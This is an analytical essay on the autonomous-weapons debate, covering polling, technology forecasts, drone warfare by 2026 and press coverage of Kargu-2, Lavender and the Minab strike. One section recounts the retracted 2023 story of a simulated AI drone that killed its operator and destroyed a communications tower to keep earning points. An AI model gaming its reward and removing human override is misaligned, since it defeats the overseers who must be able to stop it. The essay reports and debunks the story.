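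Carpenter tested this with a survey of 1,000 American adults, which the polling company YouGov ran between 10 and 12 May 2013. YouGov matched the sample to the population on traits such as age, race, income and party. In Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), she reported that 55 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 per cent of all respondents opposed them strongly. Another 16 per cent were somewhat in favour, 10 per cent were strongly in favour, and 18 per cent were not sure. In a second question, 53 per cent supported the campaign for a ban.

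Carpenter varied the wording of her survey to see whether the name made a difference, as she explains in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter*. In the first question, half the respondents read dry military language about robotic weapons and the other half read about "lethal robots". In the second, half were asked about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and the others about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She found almost no difference, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error.

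That margin was 3.6 percentage points, according to the university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). But it applies to a percentage for all 1,000 people, and the margin for a difference between two halves of the sample is about twice as large, roughly 7 points. So the survey makes it very unlikely that the name created the public's opposition, but it could have missed a shift of four or five points.

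Carpenter also asked people which popular films they had seen, half of them before the question about weapons and half after. Neither being asked about films first nor having seen *The Terminator* made a significant difference to their views on the weapons. Opponents most often said that machines could not match human judgement of a situation, and many mentioned accountability or empathy. One undecided respondent did write "the terminator in real life".

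The press release emphasised that 73 per cent of active-duty troops opposed the weapons, the highest share of any group. This would count against the view that only civilians influenced by films disliked them. But active-duty troops make up less than 1 per cent of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include fewer than ten of them. The figure of 63 per cent for veterans, a much larger group, is more reliable.

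In 2018 Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in International Studies Quarterly. They wrote in Good Authority that, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, neither the name nor the reminder about films had a significant effect, as before. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if the film questions came first. This effect appeared only among the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter called it strong, though their summary gives no figure.

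The 2018 article's design matches the 2013 survey so closely that both probably analyse the same answers, in which case the article is not independent confirmation. The result about fans is also hard to interpret, because the researchers could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched. Fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons.

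ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Scharre's book, in which he wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Neither analysis could answer that question. Reminding people of a film can show whether the reminder changes their answers, but not what they would have thought if they had grown up without such films, and hardly any American in 2013 had done so. Carpenter acknowledged that her survey covered only the United States. A similar survey in countries where few people know the films would come closer to answering Scharre's question.

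In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether context changed people's views of the weapons. He asked some people a question like Carpenter's without any context. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were, or were not, more effective than the alternatives. According to Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), 48 per cent of those given no context opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

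Carpenter objected that he had given people reasons to favour the weapons and none to oppose them, such as civilian deaths or a malfunction. She thought this measured how far people would abandon their moral views when an expert invited them to, and compared it to asking about torture after telling people that torture works. She also wrote that 50 per cent remained strongly opposed even after reading his scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the 48 per cent who were opposed without reading them.

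Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He said Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, and he wanted to know whether that opposition would hold, so he left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse. He added that most people know little about the subject, so their answers may not reflect settled opinions, and that politicians and campaigners will frame it for them anyway.

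Carpenter said that Horowitz's baseline confirmed hers. Opponents did outnumber supporters in both surveys, but by 29 points in hers and only 10 in his. Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, so his survey is less reliable than hers as a measure of the whole country. His experiment still shows that a reason to want the weapons can change people's answers. A change of name gives them no such reason, which may be why Carpenter found so little effect.

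### What officials dare to support

All of these studies asked ordinary Americans whether they were for or against the weapons. They suggest that a frightening name or a reminder of a film has little effect on public opinion. They do not test whether the science-fiction charge affects what officials are willing to support. A diplomat who thinks the weapons are dangerous may still not want to tell her minister about killer robots, because she worries that her colleagues might laugh, even if the public has good reasons to be afraid.

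A reader of Carpenter's post about the name made almost this point in 2013, suggesting that the name might make the issue easier to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. But her questions could not measure belittling, because someone can oppose killer robots and still think it silly for the United Nations to spend a week on them.

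The evidence that people made this charge is mostly testimony, such as that of the campaigners who turned ICRAC away. Those campaigners were not officials, but some officials made the charge too. In New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Christopher Ford, then a senior official at the US State Department, complained that policy debates had to struggle through "endless Terminator tropes", for which he blamed activists. Activists had used the name, but journalists had been using the film for years before they did. According to Russell, a Russian ambassador also dismissed the subject as science fiction in 2017.

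Ford and the ambassador both represented governments with military reasons to oppose a treaty, so the charge may have given them a convenient argument without influencing their decision. Its effect on governments with no such weapons to protect would be more revealing. Many of them came to Geneva in 2014 despite the headlines, and 152 states voted for the resolution that the General Assembly adopted in December 2023, so ridicule did not keep most governments away for good, though it may have made some slower or more cautious. An experiment could test this by giving officials the same briefing with and without a picture of the Terminator, and asking whether they would recommend that their government sponsor a resolution.

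Campaigners had their own reasons to dislike the film. *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, notes that people often use the Terminator scenario to dismiss questions about the quality of human control over new weapons. Some of those questions were about equipment armies already had, such as the C-RAM gun in Iraq.

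## Forecasts about the technology and what happened

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch reported in *Losing Humanity* that some military and robotics experts had predicted engineers could develop autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. Russell could not understand why anyone believed this. He recalled in *Issues in Science and Technology* that his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". By 2015 he thought all the components already existed. In November 2017 a Russian ambassador, angry at one of his talks in Geneva, told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

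The forecasters had different weapons in mind. They also made different kinds of predictions, some about what engineers could build and others about what armies and terrorists would do, and a person can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### Where the dates came from

The official estimates Human Rights Watch quoted were all shorter than its own headline figure. The US Air Force predicted in 2010 that humans would be "the weakest component" in many systems by 2030. A US office that plans ground robots expected "full-autonomy packages" by 2020. Britain's Ministry of Defence thought in 2011 that real artificial intelligence might arrive in 5 to 15 years, and fully autonomous swarms in 2025.

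Human Rights Watch also allowed that the weapons might come "even sooner", as the South China Morning Post reported at the time. The Nobel laureates' 2014 statement, signed by 14 people and six organisations, appears in Afri's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*. It attributes an estimate of 20 to 30 years to some experts and an earlier date to others, so Russell's complaint, which recalled the laureates as insisting on the longer estimate, was a little unfair.

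The British date of 2025 has less support than it appears to. It comes from a diagram in the original document (UK Ministry of Defence, 2011) that plots ten levels of autonomy, from remote control to fully autonomous swarms, against calendar years. The US Air Force's research laboratory devised the levels, and the ministry warned in a footnote that the levels used a different definition of autonomy from its own.

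The ministry's text is more useful. The ministry expected software to recognise "difficult" objects, such as one person in a crowd, within two five-year periods, or by about 2020. It also described aircraft lighter than 25 grams that might carry weapons for use against people. They would be cheap enough to throw away and hard to stop in large numbers, though batteries, rain, wind and dust would cause trouble. This official British document described a weapon close to the one in *Slaughterbots* six years before the film came out.

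The other two dates come from Russell's memory. He didn't name his colleagues or say exactly what they thought 18 months would produce. Russia's written statements from the period show the same impatience as the ambassador, on slightly different grounds. Defense One (2017) reported Russia's complaint about the lack of working samples, and a working paper by the Russian Federation (2018) objected to "speculative discussions divorced from reality". Both complaints are about the present, and are consistent with the weapons being two years away or thirty.

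Whether autonomous weapons existed in 2012 depends on the definition. The Harpy, already in service, met the Pentagon's definition, so by that standard even a forecast of 18 months was too long. Human Rights Watch meant a more capable machine that could cope with open and unpredictable surroundings, and it followed Sharkey in classing the Phalanx gun as automatic rather than autonomous.

One of Human Rights Watch's own examples was the sentry robots that South Korea had installed on its border with the North in 2010. They carried machine guns and could detect a person two miles away in daylight, and a soldier had to give the order to fire. But the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum had reported that the robot also had an automatic mode. Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that the South Korean government had at first said so too, then changed its position and removed the statements from its websites.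 If he was right, an existing robot could already operate in a way close to the weapon that Human Rights Watch expected in 20 to 30 years.

### What *Slaughterbots* showed

Russell decided to make a film after meeting a very senior Pentagon official. As he told Crowder (2017), of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the official assured him with a straight face that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell concluded that if this man didn't know what worried researchers, probably nobody else did. He wrote a one-page outline, but little of it survived. The production company thought of building the film around a chief executive's sales pitch.

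The film lasts just under eight minutes. On stage, the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a palm-sized drone that has face recognition, can dodge, and carries a small explosive charge. The drone flies at a mannequin and blows open its skull. He explains how customers could use such drones for selective mass attacks. The film then shows a series of atrocities for which nobody claims responsibility, against members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says people can still prevent this future.

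The drone was entirely computer-generated, even when shown in the actor's hand, yet many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The film soon had millions of views. News outlets gradually began to illustrate autonomous weapons with stills from it instead of pictures of Terminators, which Russell considered a pleasing side effect.

His own forecasts were more careful than the film. He told Crowder that a good team could take a few months to build a single quadcopter that would fly into a building, find a particular person by face and hand them a rose. A miniature, mass-produced, armed version that could evade defences would take longer, perhaps under two years if a government ran a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The armed version would need a lot of engineering but no research breakthrough, partly because a weapon that works half the time is good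 enough. He thought that people who said such weapons were decades away either didn't know what they were talking about or didn't believe what they said.

When Crowder asked whether the drones were really as unstoppable as the chief executive claimed, Russell replied, "Well, of course, he would say that", but he knew of no effective defence. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and he doubted it would work against a big swarm.

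He also made two forecasts that the film left out. He predicted that small groups with a few dozen drones would have no reason to make them autonomous, because human pilots would do better, so autonomy would matter only to someone who wanted to launch tens of thousands. He put the odds of a ban within ten years below 50%.

### Scharre's objections

In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, December 2017), Scharre wrote that the video "works great" as propaganda but fails miserably as an argument for a ban. He called the future it showed "very much science fiction".

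Unlike the Russian ambassador, he didn't mean that nobody could build the drone. Marks (2020), in *The Case for Killer Robots*, a book by an engineer who wants America to develop such weapons, quotes Scharre as saying that the technology was plausible "but basically everything else is a bunch of malarkey". Scharre thought the story depended on four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces:

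- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He considered these questionable at best. The American government, he pointed out, was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. He also wrote that anyone could turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon, and that governments could no more keep the means to do so from terrorists than they can stop people driving cars into crowds. This argument undercuts the film's claim that a treaty is the remedy, but in making it he accepted the film-makers' point that some terrorists will have autonomous drones.

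Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum with Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. In his response, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would react to it.

In an interview with Crowder, Russell answered the point about terrorists by comparing autonomous weapons to chemical weapons. Recipes for chemical weapons are on the internet, but nobody mass-produces them because a treaty bans them. Likewise, a ban on autonomous weapons would only have to stop production in factories, not in every garage. Russell told the journalists Harter and Whittell that swarms would spread easily "once major powers initiate mass production".

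Three of Scharre's assumptions matter only to the film's version of the danger, in which unknown attackers get hold of the drones and defences fail. In the version that Russell had put to diplomats in 2015, the owner of the drones could be a government that wanted to kill the men of a city it had besieged. That government would not need to steal the drones, so Scharre's doubts about terrorists do little to answer Russell's version. His doubt that governments would build such weapons at all still applies fully, so the main question is whether governments would mass-produce them.

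Others doubted that anyone would choose such weapons for mass killing. Peter Lee, who studies politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, argued in The Conversation that tiny drones for selective killing on a mass scale would be extremely expensive and beyond the reach of terrorists and most armies. He noted that killers in Rwanda in 1994 murdered 850,000 people in three months, mainly with machetes and garden tools. Steve Wright replied in the same debate that many lethal drones were only semi-autonomous because of legal constraints, and could do much more if their owners allowed it.

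A commenter on the LessWrong post *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* later made Lee's point that terrorists could kill more people with less effort using a rifle or a truck than using drones, but thought drones would be useful for assassinations.

### What armies and armed groups were using by 2026

A homing function that engineers call terminal guidance spread in Ukraine. A pilot flies a small explosive drone by video, finds a truck or a soldier, and marks the target on the screen. Software then steers the drone over the final distance, even if jamming cuts the radio link. One Ukrainian officer said that a soldier picks the target and the drones "do the rest", according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Under the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the specific target. Undark's *The Technology for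 Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes drones in Ukraine that can target people by themselves, although for now a human directs them to do so.

Schmitt and Thurnher argued in 2013 that jamming would force armies to take people out of the loop, and the Modern War Institute at West Point still lists greater autonomy among the ways round it. But Russian and Ukrainian forces have got round jamming with drones that trail a long optical fibre. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, and radio signals cannot disturb it, so a person stays in control of the weapon all the way to the target.

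In 2014 Scharre forecast that swarms of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate like wolves in a pack could be much more effective than vehicles that simply attack together. The Nation reported in 2024 that the technology for this was in its infancy. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that such swarming is still absent from the battlefield in Ukraine, but warns planners against concluding that swarms have no value.

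The drone in the film also remains unbuilt, as far as anyone outside governments knows. About three years after the film came out, a sceptic commenting on the post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* said that nobody was publicly developing such a drone, and took this as a sign that doing so was not so easy or useful. Choussat (2026) wrote in July that most of the necessary technology existed. Fist-sized reconnaissance drones were flying at the front, and the Russian V2U, a larger attack drone, could track people. Some tiny drones could hunt mosquitoes. But Choussat called the V2U semi-autonomous and described miniature autonomous weapons as still on their way.

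Older weapons that fit the definition, such as the Harpy and the Phalanx, stayed in service throughout the debate. The best-known report of a newer weapon choosing its own human targets is the UN investigators' account of the Kargu-2 in Libya.

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used a data system called Lavender to select people to attack based on patterns in their behaviour. Undark cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which found "little human oversight". Most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude Lavender because it doesn't fire anything, even though it did much of the selecting. The forecasters discussed above had imagined a single machine that would both choose a person and kill him, and none of them predicted this arrangement.

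### How Scharre's assumptions have fared

Governments have mass-produced small lethal drones. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones, and Russia was sending cheap ones over Ukraine every night to overwhelm its defences. Lee's belief that only the most advanced societies could afford drone killing on a large scale now looks wrong. Scharre had doubted, more narrowly, that governments would build tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, and there is no public evidence that any has.

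In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators around the city of Kherson had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with human-piloted drones. Russell had been right that pilots would be good enough for small attacks, but he had expected them to become impractical somewhere in the tens of thousands of drones. Armies have flown many more than that with pilots by spreading the flights over months and years.

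Terrorists and other armed groups have used more drones, as both men expected. In early 2018, someone sent 13 homemade aircraft against a Russian air base in Syria, and attackers steered three explosive boats at a Saudi oil tanker in the Red Sea. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that such attacks would become more frequent, larger and more autonomous, and would eventually involve swarms, but not on a scale that would make the drones weapons of mass destruction.

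Since late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen, which Iran arms, has repeatedly launched drones at merchant ships. In January 2024 a drone from a militia also armed by Iran killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The film showed military weapons getting out of their owners' control, and Scharre thought governments could prevent that. Neither gave much attention to the possibility that a government would deliberately supply the weapons to armed groups.

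The most striking coordinated attack came from a state, Ukraine, which struck Russian bombers at their bases with 117 drones in June 2025 (discussed in Schneier on Security's *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack*). Agents had smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks, and President Zelensky said that each had its own operator. A national intelligence service needed more than a year to prepare the attack, which supports Scharre's doubt that terrorists could do the same. But Russia failed to stop it, even though it was at war and had plenty of air defences.

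Neither the film nor Scharre forecast defences well. The film's drones "cannot be stopped", but soldiers stop drones every day, often by jamming them. Scharre made stopping them sound easy by suggesting chicken wire. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a Ukrainian prototype that closely resembles his suggestion, a long strand of razor wire that a motor spins across the ground to shred the optical fibres of passing drones. It adds that the device may not be practical and that every countermeasure can be beaten too. The Modern War Institute likewise expects the advantage to shift back and forth between attackers and defenders as each adapts.

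Cities are harder to protect than trenches. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls the technology for stopping small drones underdeveloped and points out that jamming drones also disrupts nearby radios and mobile phones. Russell had told Crowder that defenders would need equipment in place almost everywhere someone might attack, and that still looks true for protecting civilians.

### The forecasts side by side

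The table separates forecasts about capability, meaning what engineers could build, from forecasts about use.

| Speaker | Year | Forecast | About | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2011 | Software can recognise one person in a crowd by about 2020 | Capability | Roughly right; companies were selling face recognition by 2018 |
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2011 | Fully autonomous swarms around 2025, in a borrowed diagram | Capability | Not seen on the battlefield in Ukraine |
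| Human Rights Watch | 2012 | Autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years, or sooner | Capability | Too long for weapons like the Harpy, which already existed; still open for the more capable robot it described |
| Russell's robotics colleagues | By 2015 | "18 months, tops" | Capability | Right for a simple weapon; too short if they meant a miniature one ready for mass use |
| Russian ambassador | 2017 | Not for another 25 or 30 years | Capability | Nine years later most of the technology exists, some of it in Russian drones |
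| Russell | 2017 | Miniature armed drones in under two years, with a crash project | Capability | Untested, since no government is known to have tried |
| *Slaughterbots* | 2017 | Unknown attackers kill crowds of chosen people with swarms | Use | Has not happened |
| Russell | 2017 | Small groups will pilot their drones by hand | Use | Right so far |
| Scharre | 2017 | Governments are unlikely to mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction | Use | Right so far, though they make other small drones by the million |
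| Scharre | 2018 | Armed groups will launch more, larger and more autonomous attacks, short of mass destruction | Use | Right about number and scale; little sign yet of swarms |

Russell forecast the technology's capability more accurately than the campaigners or the diplomats did, and Scharre forecast its use more accurately than the film did. Each was most accurate on the subject he knew best, which was software for Russell and armies for Scharre. But not much time has passed, and Scharre's forecasts are easier to score well on so far, because every year without a massacre counts in their favour, although a single massacre would refute them.

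### Near, but not yet here

Campaigners wanted a ban before any army had the weapons. For that, the weapons had to be close enough to concern foreign ministers but distant enough that no army would have to give any up. A forecast of twenty to thirty years suited this well, as did the statement in *Losing Humanity* that such weapons "do not yet exist". Human Rights Watch could defend that statement more easily because it classed missile defences as precursors.

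It would be too cynical to say that Human Rights Watch chose the figure for this reason. If it had wanted to alarm people, it could have put the British date of 2025 in its summary, but it left that date in the body. An organisation that feared looking silly might well have preferred the longer estimate. Russell had the opposite incentive because he wanted governments to act quickly, and he had no reason to dwell on how long engineering projects usually take.

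Governments that opposed a ban relied on the weapons being far off. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported what governments said in Geneva in the week of the film's premiere. Acheson was writing for a disarmament group that supports a ban, but the positions are on the record. Israel, whose industry had built the Harpy, spoke of the weapons' "futuristic nature" and said it was too early to define them. France and Italy said the term covered only future technology, while Egypt thought it could include existing systems. Britain described an autonomous system as one that understands "a high level of intent", which excluded almost everything then in service, and said it was too early to ban the weapons before anyone had defined them.

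The same week, the American and Israeli delegations also forecast that autonomous weapons would bring humanitarian benefits, such as less collateral damage, even though Israel considered such weapons too futuristic to define.

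## How journalists reported the first uses

In 2017, governments could still call autonomous weapons futuristic. In 2021, reporters found a UN document that seemed to show otherwise, and many of their stories were more definite than the document.

### A paragraph about Libya

The passage that became famous is on page 17 of United Nations (2021), a 548-page report by a panel of experts that the Security Council had asked to track breaches of its arms embargo on Libya. It describes how forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove back Khalifa Haftar's army in 2020. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter about the size of a dinner plate that carries explosives.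 The panel added that these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The word "or" leaves it unclear whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone or whether crews carried out the attacks with the larger Bayraktar drones. The sentence about programming describes only what the weapon could do. Operating without a data link doesn't prove that a weapon is autonomous, since many homing missiles don't need one either. The word "find" suggests more than that, but the panel didn't explain it. The panel didn't name anyone killed by a Kargu-2, but it wrote that Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems "suffered significant casualties", which may refer to their crews or only to the vehicles. Its sources for this part of the report included confidential military contacts and social media commentary.

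The panel had little reason to be more exact. Sending the drone to Libya broke the embargo, however the drone chose its targets.

In May 2021 New Scientist reported that drones "may have" attacked people autonomously for the first time. Other outlets were less careful. NPR ran a headline attributing to the UN the claim that an army had used a drone with "a mind of its own", and the New York Post wrote of a drone that had hunted down a human without being told to. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the UN panel had heavily implied that people died but pointed out that it never said so. That June the head of STM, the drone's manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia that the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had advertised an autonomous mode, so its denial is also weak evidence.

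The report helped campaigners, who could now point to a real battlefield, and embarrassed officials who had said such weapons were decades away. But some campaigners overstated its findings. Russell, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, added the word "autonomously" before the panel's phrase about hunting. He also thought the attacks broke the law because the fighters were in full retreat, though the law of war generally lets an army attack retreating soldiers who haven't surrendered.

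### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society published a summary and asked in its heading whether Skynet was already here. According to the summary, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator gave or refused permission for each attack. The drone lost points when the operator refused, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop its attacks.

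Newspapers around the world reported the story at the start of June, mostly relying on the society's summary. An Air Force spokeswoman then told Insider that the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Vice replaced its headline with one about the correction.

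Hamilton's last point was partly fair. A program that learns by maximising a score will use whatever actions raise it, and researchers have many harmless examples of programs that cheat at games this way. But a drone could have learned to kill its operator only if someone had built a simulation in which it could attack the operator and the operator's death ended the refusals. A reporter who had asked why anyone would include that might have uncovered the mistake before publishing.

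Reporters trusted the story because of who told it. If a campaigner had described the same scenario, most editors would probably have called it science fiction. Hamilton lost some credibility, as did people who had shared the story as proof that AI would turn on its makers. The reporters who asked the Air Force to confirm it fared best. The correction took only a day or so because the claim concerned a single organisation that could ask its own staff, whereas nobody could check the reported attack on a road in Libya that way.

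### Lavender

Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli data system, began in April 2024, when Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. He based it on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used the system. The Guardian published their accounts at the same time.

The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff had checked a sample by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. After that, the officers said, they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20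 civilians for one junior militant, and that another program alerted them when a marked man had gone home to his family.

If the error rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working without a break could have approved all 37,000 names in under nine days. But the list was of suspects, and the officers did not claim that the army had attacked everyone on it. Some later retellings left out this distinction.

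The Israeli army replied that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. A week later the Guardian reported that in a 2023 talk, a colonel in Israel's signals intelligence unit had described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. Like the army, the colonel had stressed that people made the decisions, but his account was hard to reconcile with the army's denial.

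In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, which supported one of the most serious claims in the investigation. The 20-second checks and the 90 per cent figure still rest mainly on the unnamed officers' accounts. +972, a small magazine, gained much credibility, and the army's categorical denial looked less believable as more evidence emerged. Both sides agree that a person approved each target, but they disagree about whether that approval was a real check.

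### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Iranian state media first reported 168 deaths, and the local prosecutor lowered the count to 156 in April. His count included 73 boys and 47 girls, yet in November Newsweek still called the school all-girls.

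Suspicion soon fell on AI. American forces had planned the opening strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions, and it uses Anthropic's language model Claude to search and summarise documents. Suspicion centred on Claude because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

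The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had looked into whether AI was to blame, and that Claude did not create targets directly. But accounts of Claude's role kept changing. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, wrote that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* made a quite different claim, that Claude itself had suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

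Albergotti's article on 18 March was an early correction. He relied on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts. The school had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the analysts missed the change. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

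Later reporting supported the part about old records. According to The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed and recorded this in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The commanders never saw the note. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry.

The explanation "humans, not AI" was also too simple, because people made the original error but the software then passed it on to other people as a recommendation. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had used the outdated record and listed the school as a recommended target for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations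 too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. The specialists who are supposed to prevent civilian deaths had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Some editors presented this as certain. IBTimes UK used the headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), although the article's summary listed reliance on AI as one of three contributing factors found by a review that the Pentagon had not released. Databases of AI accidents also differed in how cautiously they were worded. An AI-generated OECD entry, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), presented Maven's role in the bombing as fact in April, months before Bloomberg's sources described it. The AI Incident Database used "purportedly" and "reportedly" in the title of *Incident 1492*.

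The most recent published official findings come from the UN. In September its fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking a civilian object. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (Antiwar.com, 2026), the mission rejected the idea that the missiles were meant for the base next door and hit the school by accident. The mission could be right about this even if the planners thought the school was a naval building, because they would still have aimed at it. It is harder to establish whether they knew it was a school or should have found out, and the Pentagon's files probably contain the best evidence.

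The Pentagon has not published its investigation. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, but had not officially accepted responsibility. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that they were still unreleased. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision, but that is his own assessment.

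The Pentagon has lost the most credibility, partly because officials kept referring questions to an investigation whose results they then withheld. The reporters who traced the old database record gained the most credibility. Those who first blamed Claude seem to have picked the wrong software. Albergotti was right about the human error but too quick to rule out a fault in the machine.

### Software that advises

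Neither Maven nor Lavender fires anything, so neither meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls Maven a "decision-support program". Even if every state had signed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013 and kept to it, the Israeli and American armies could still have used both systems as they did. The Pentagon's directive wouldn't have stopped them either, because it governs weapons.

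Campaigners may have spent a decade focused on the wrong technology. While diplomats were arguing about how to define a killer robot, the Pentagon was relying on a target database with known faults. According to The Decoder, the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in it in 2020, and an automated replacement is years behind schedule. In March 2026 many commentators still wanted to know whether an AI had chosen the school, a question that had more to do with films about killer robots than with the missing link between two databases.

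There is also good evidence on the other side. Lavender got worldwide coverage within days, and Human Rights Watch, which had done more than anyone to publicise killer robots, analysed it and other Israeli targeting tools later that year. After Minab, Human Rights Watch published *Iran* (2026) the day after the New York Times story. It treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take feasible precautions, an argument that hardly depends on a theory about AI. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon that day whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" when he told O'Connor what worried him about such systems. He thought that staff had far too little time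 to review each target.

Attention to killer robots probably did not keep reporters away from targeting software for long, and it gave critics some of their vocabulary. It may have done more harm to lawmaking, because campaigners and diplomats built their proposals around a definition that covers only the weapon. Nobody can show that they would otherwise have written rules for target lists. Armies guard their targeting methods closely, and governments that resisted limits on a weapon would have been unlikely to accept inspectors in their intelligence offices.

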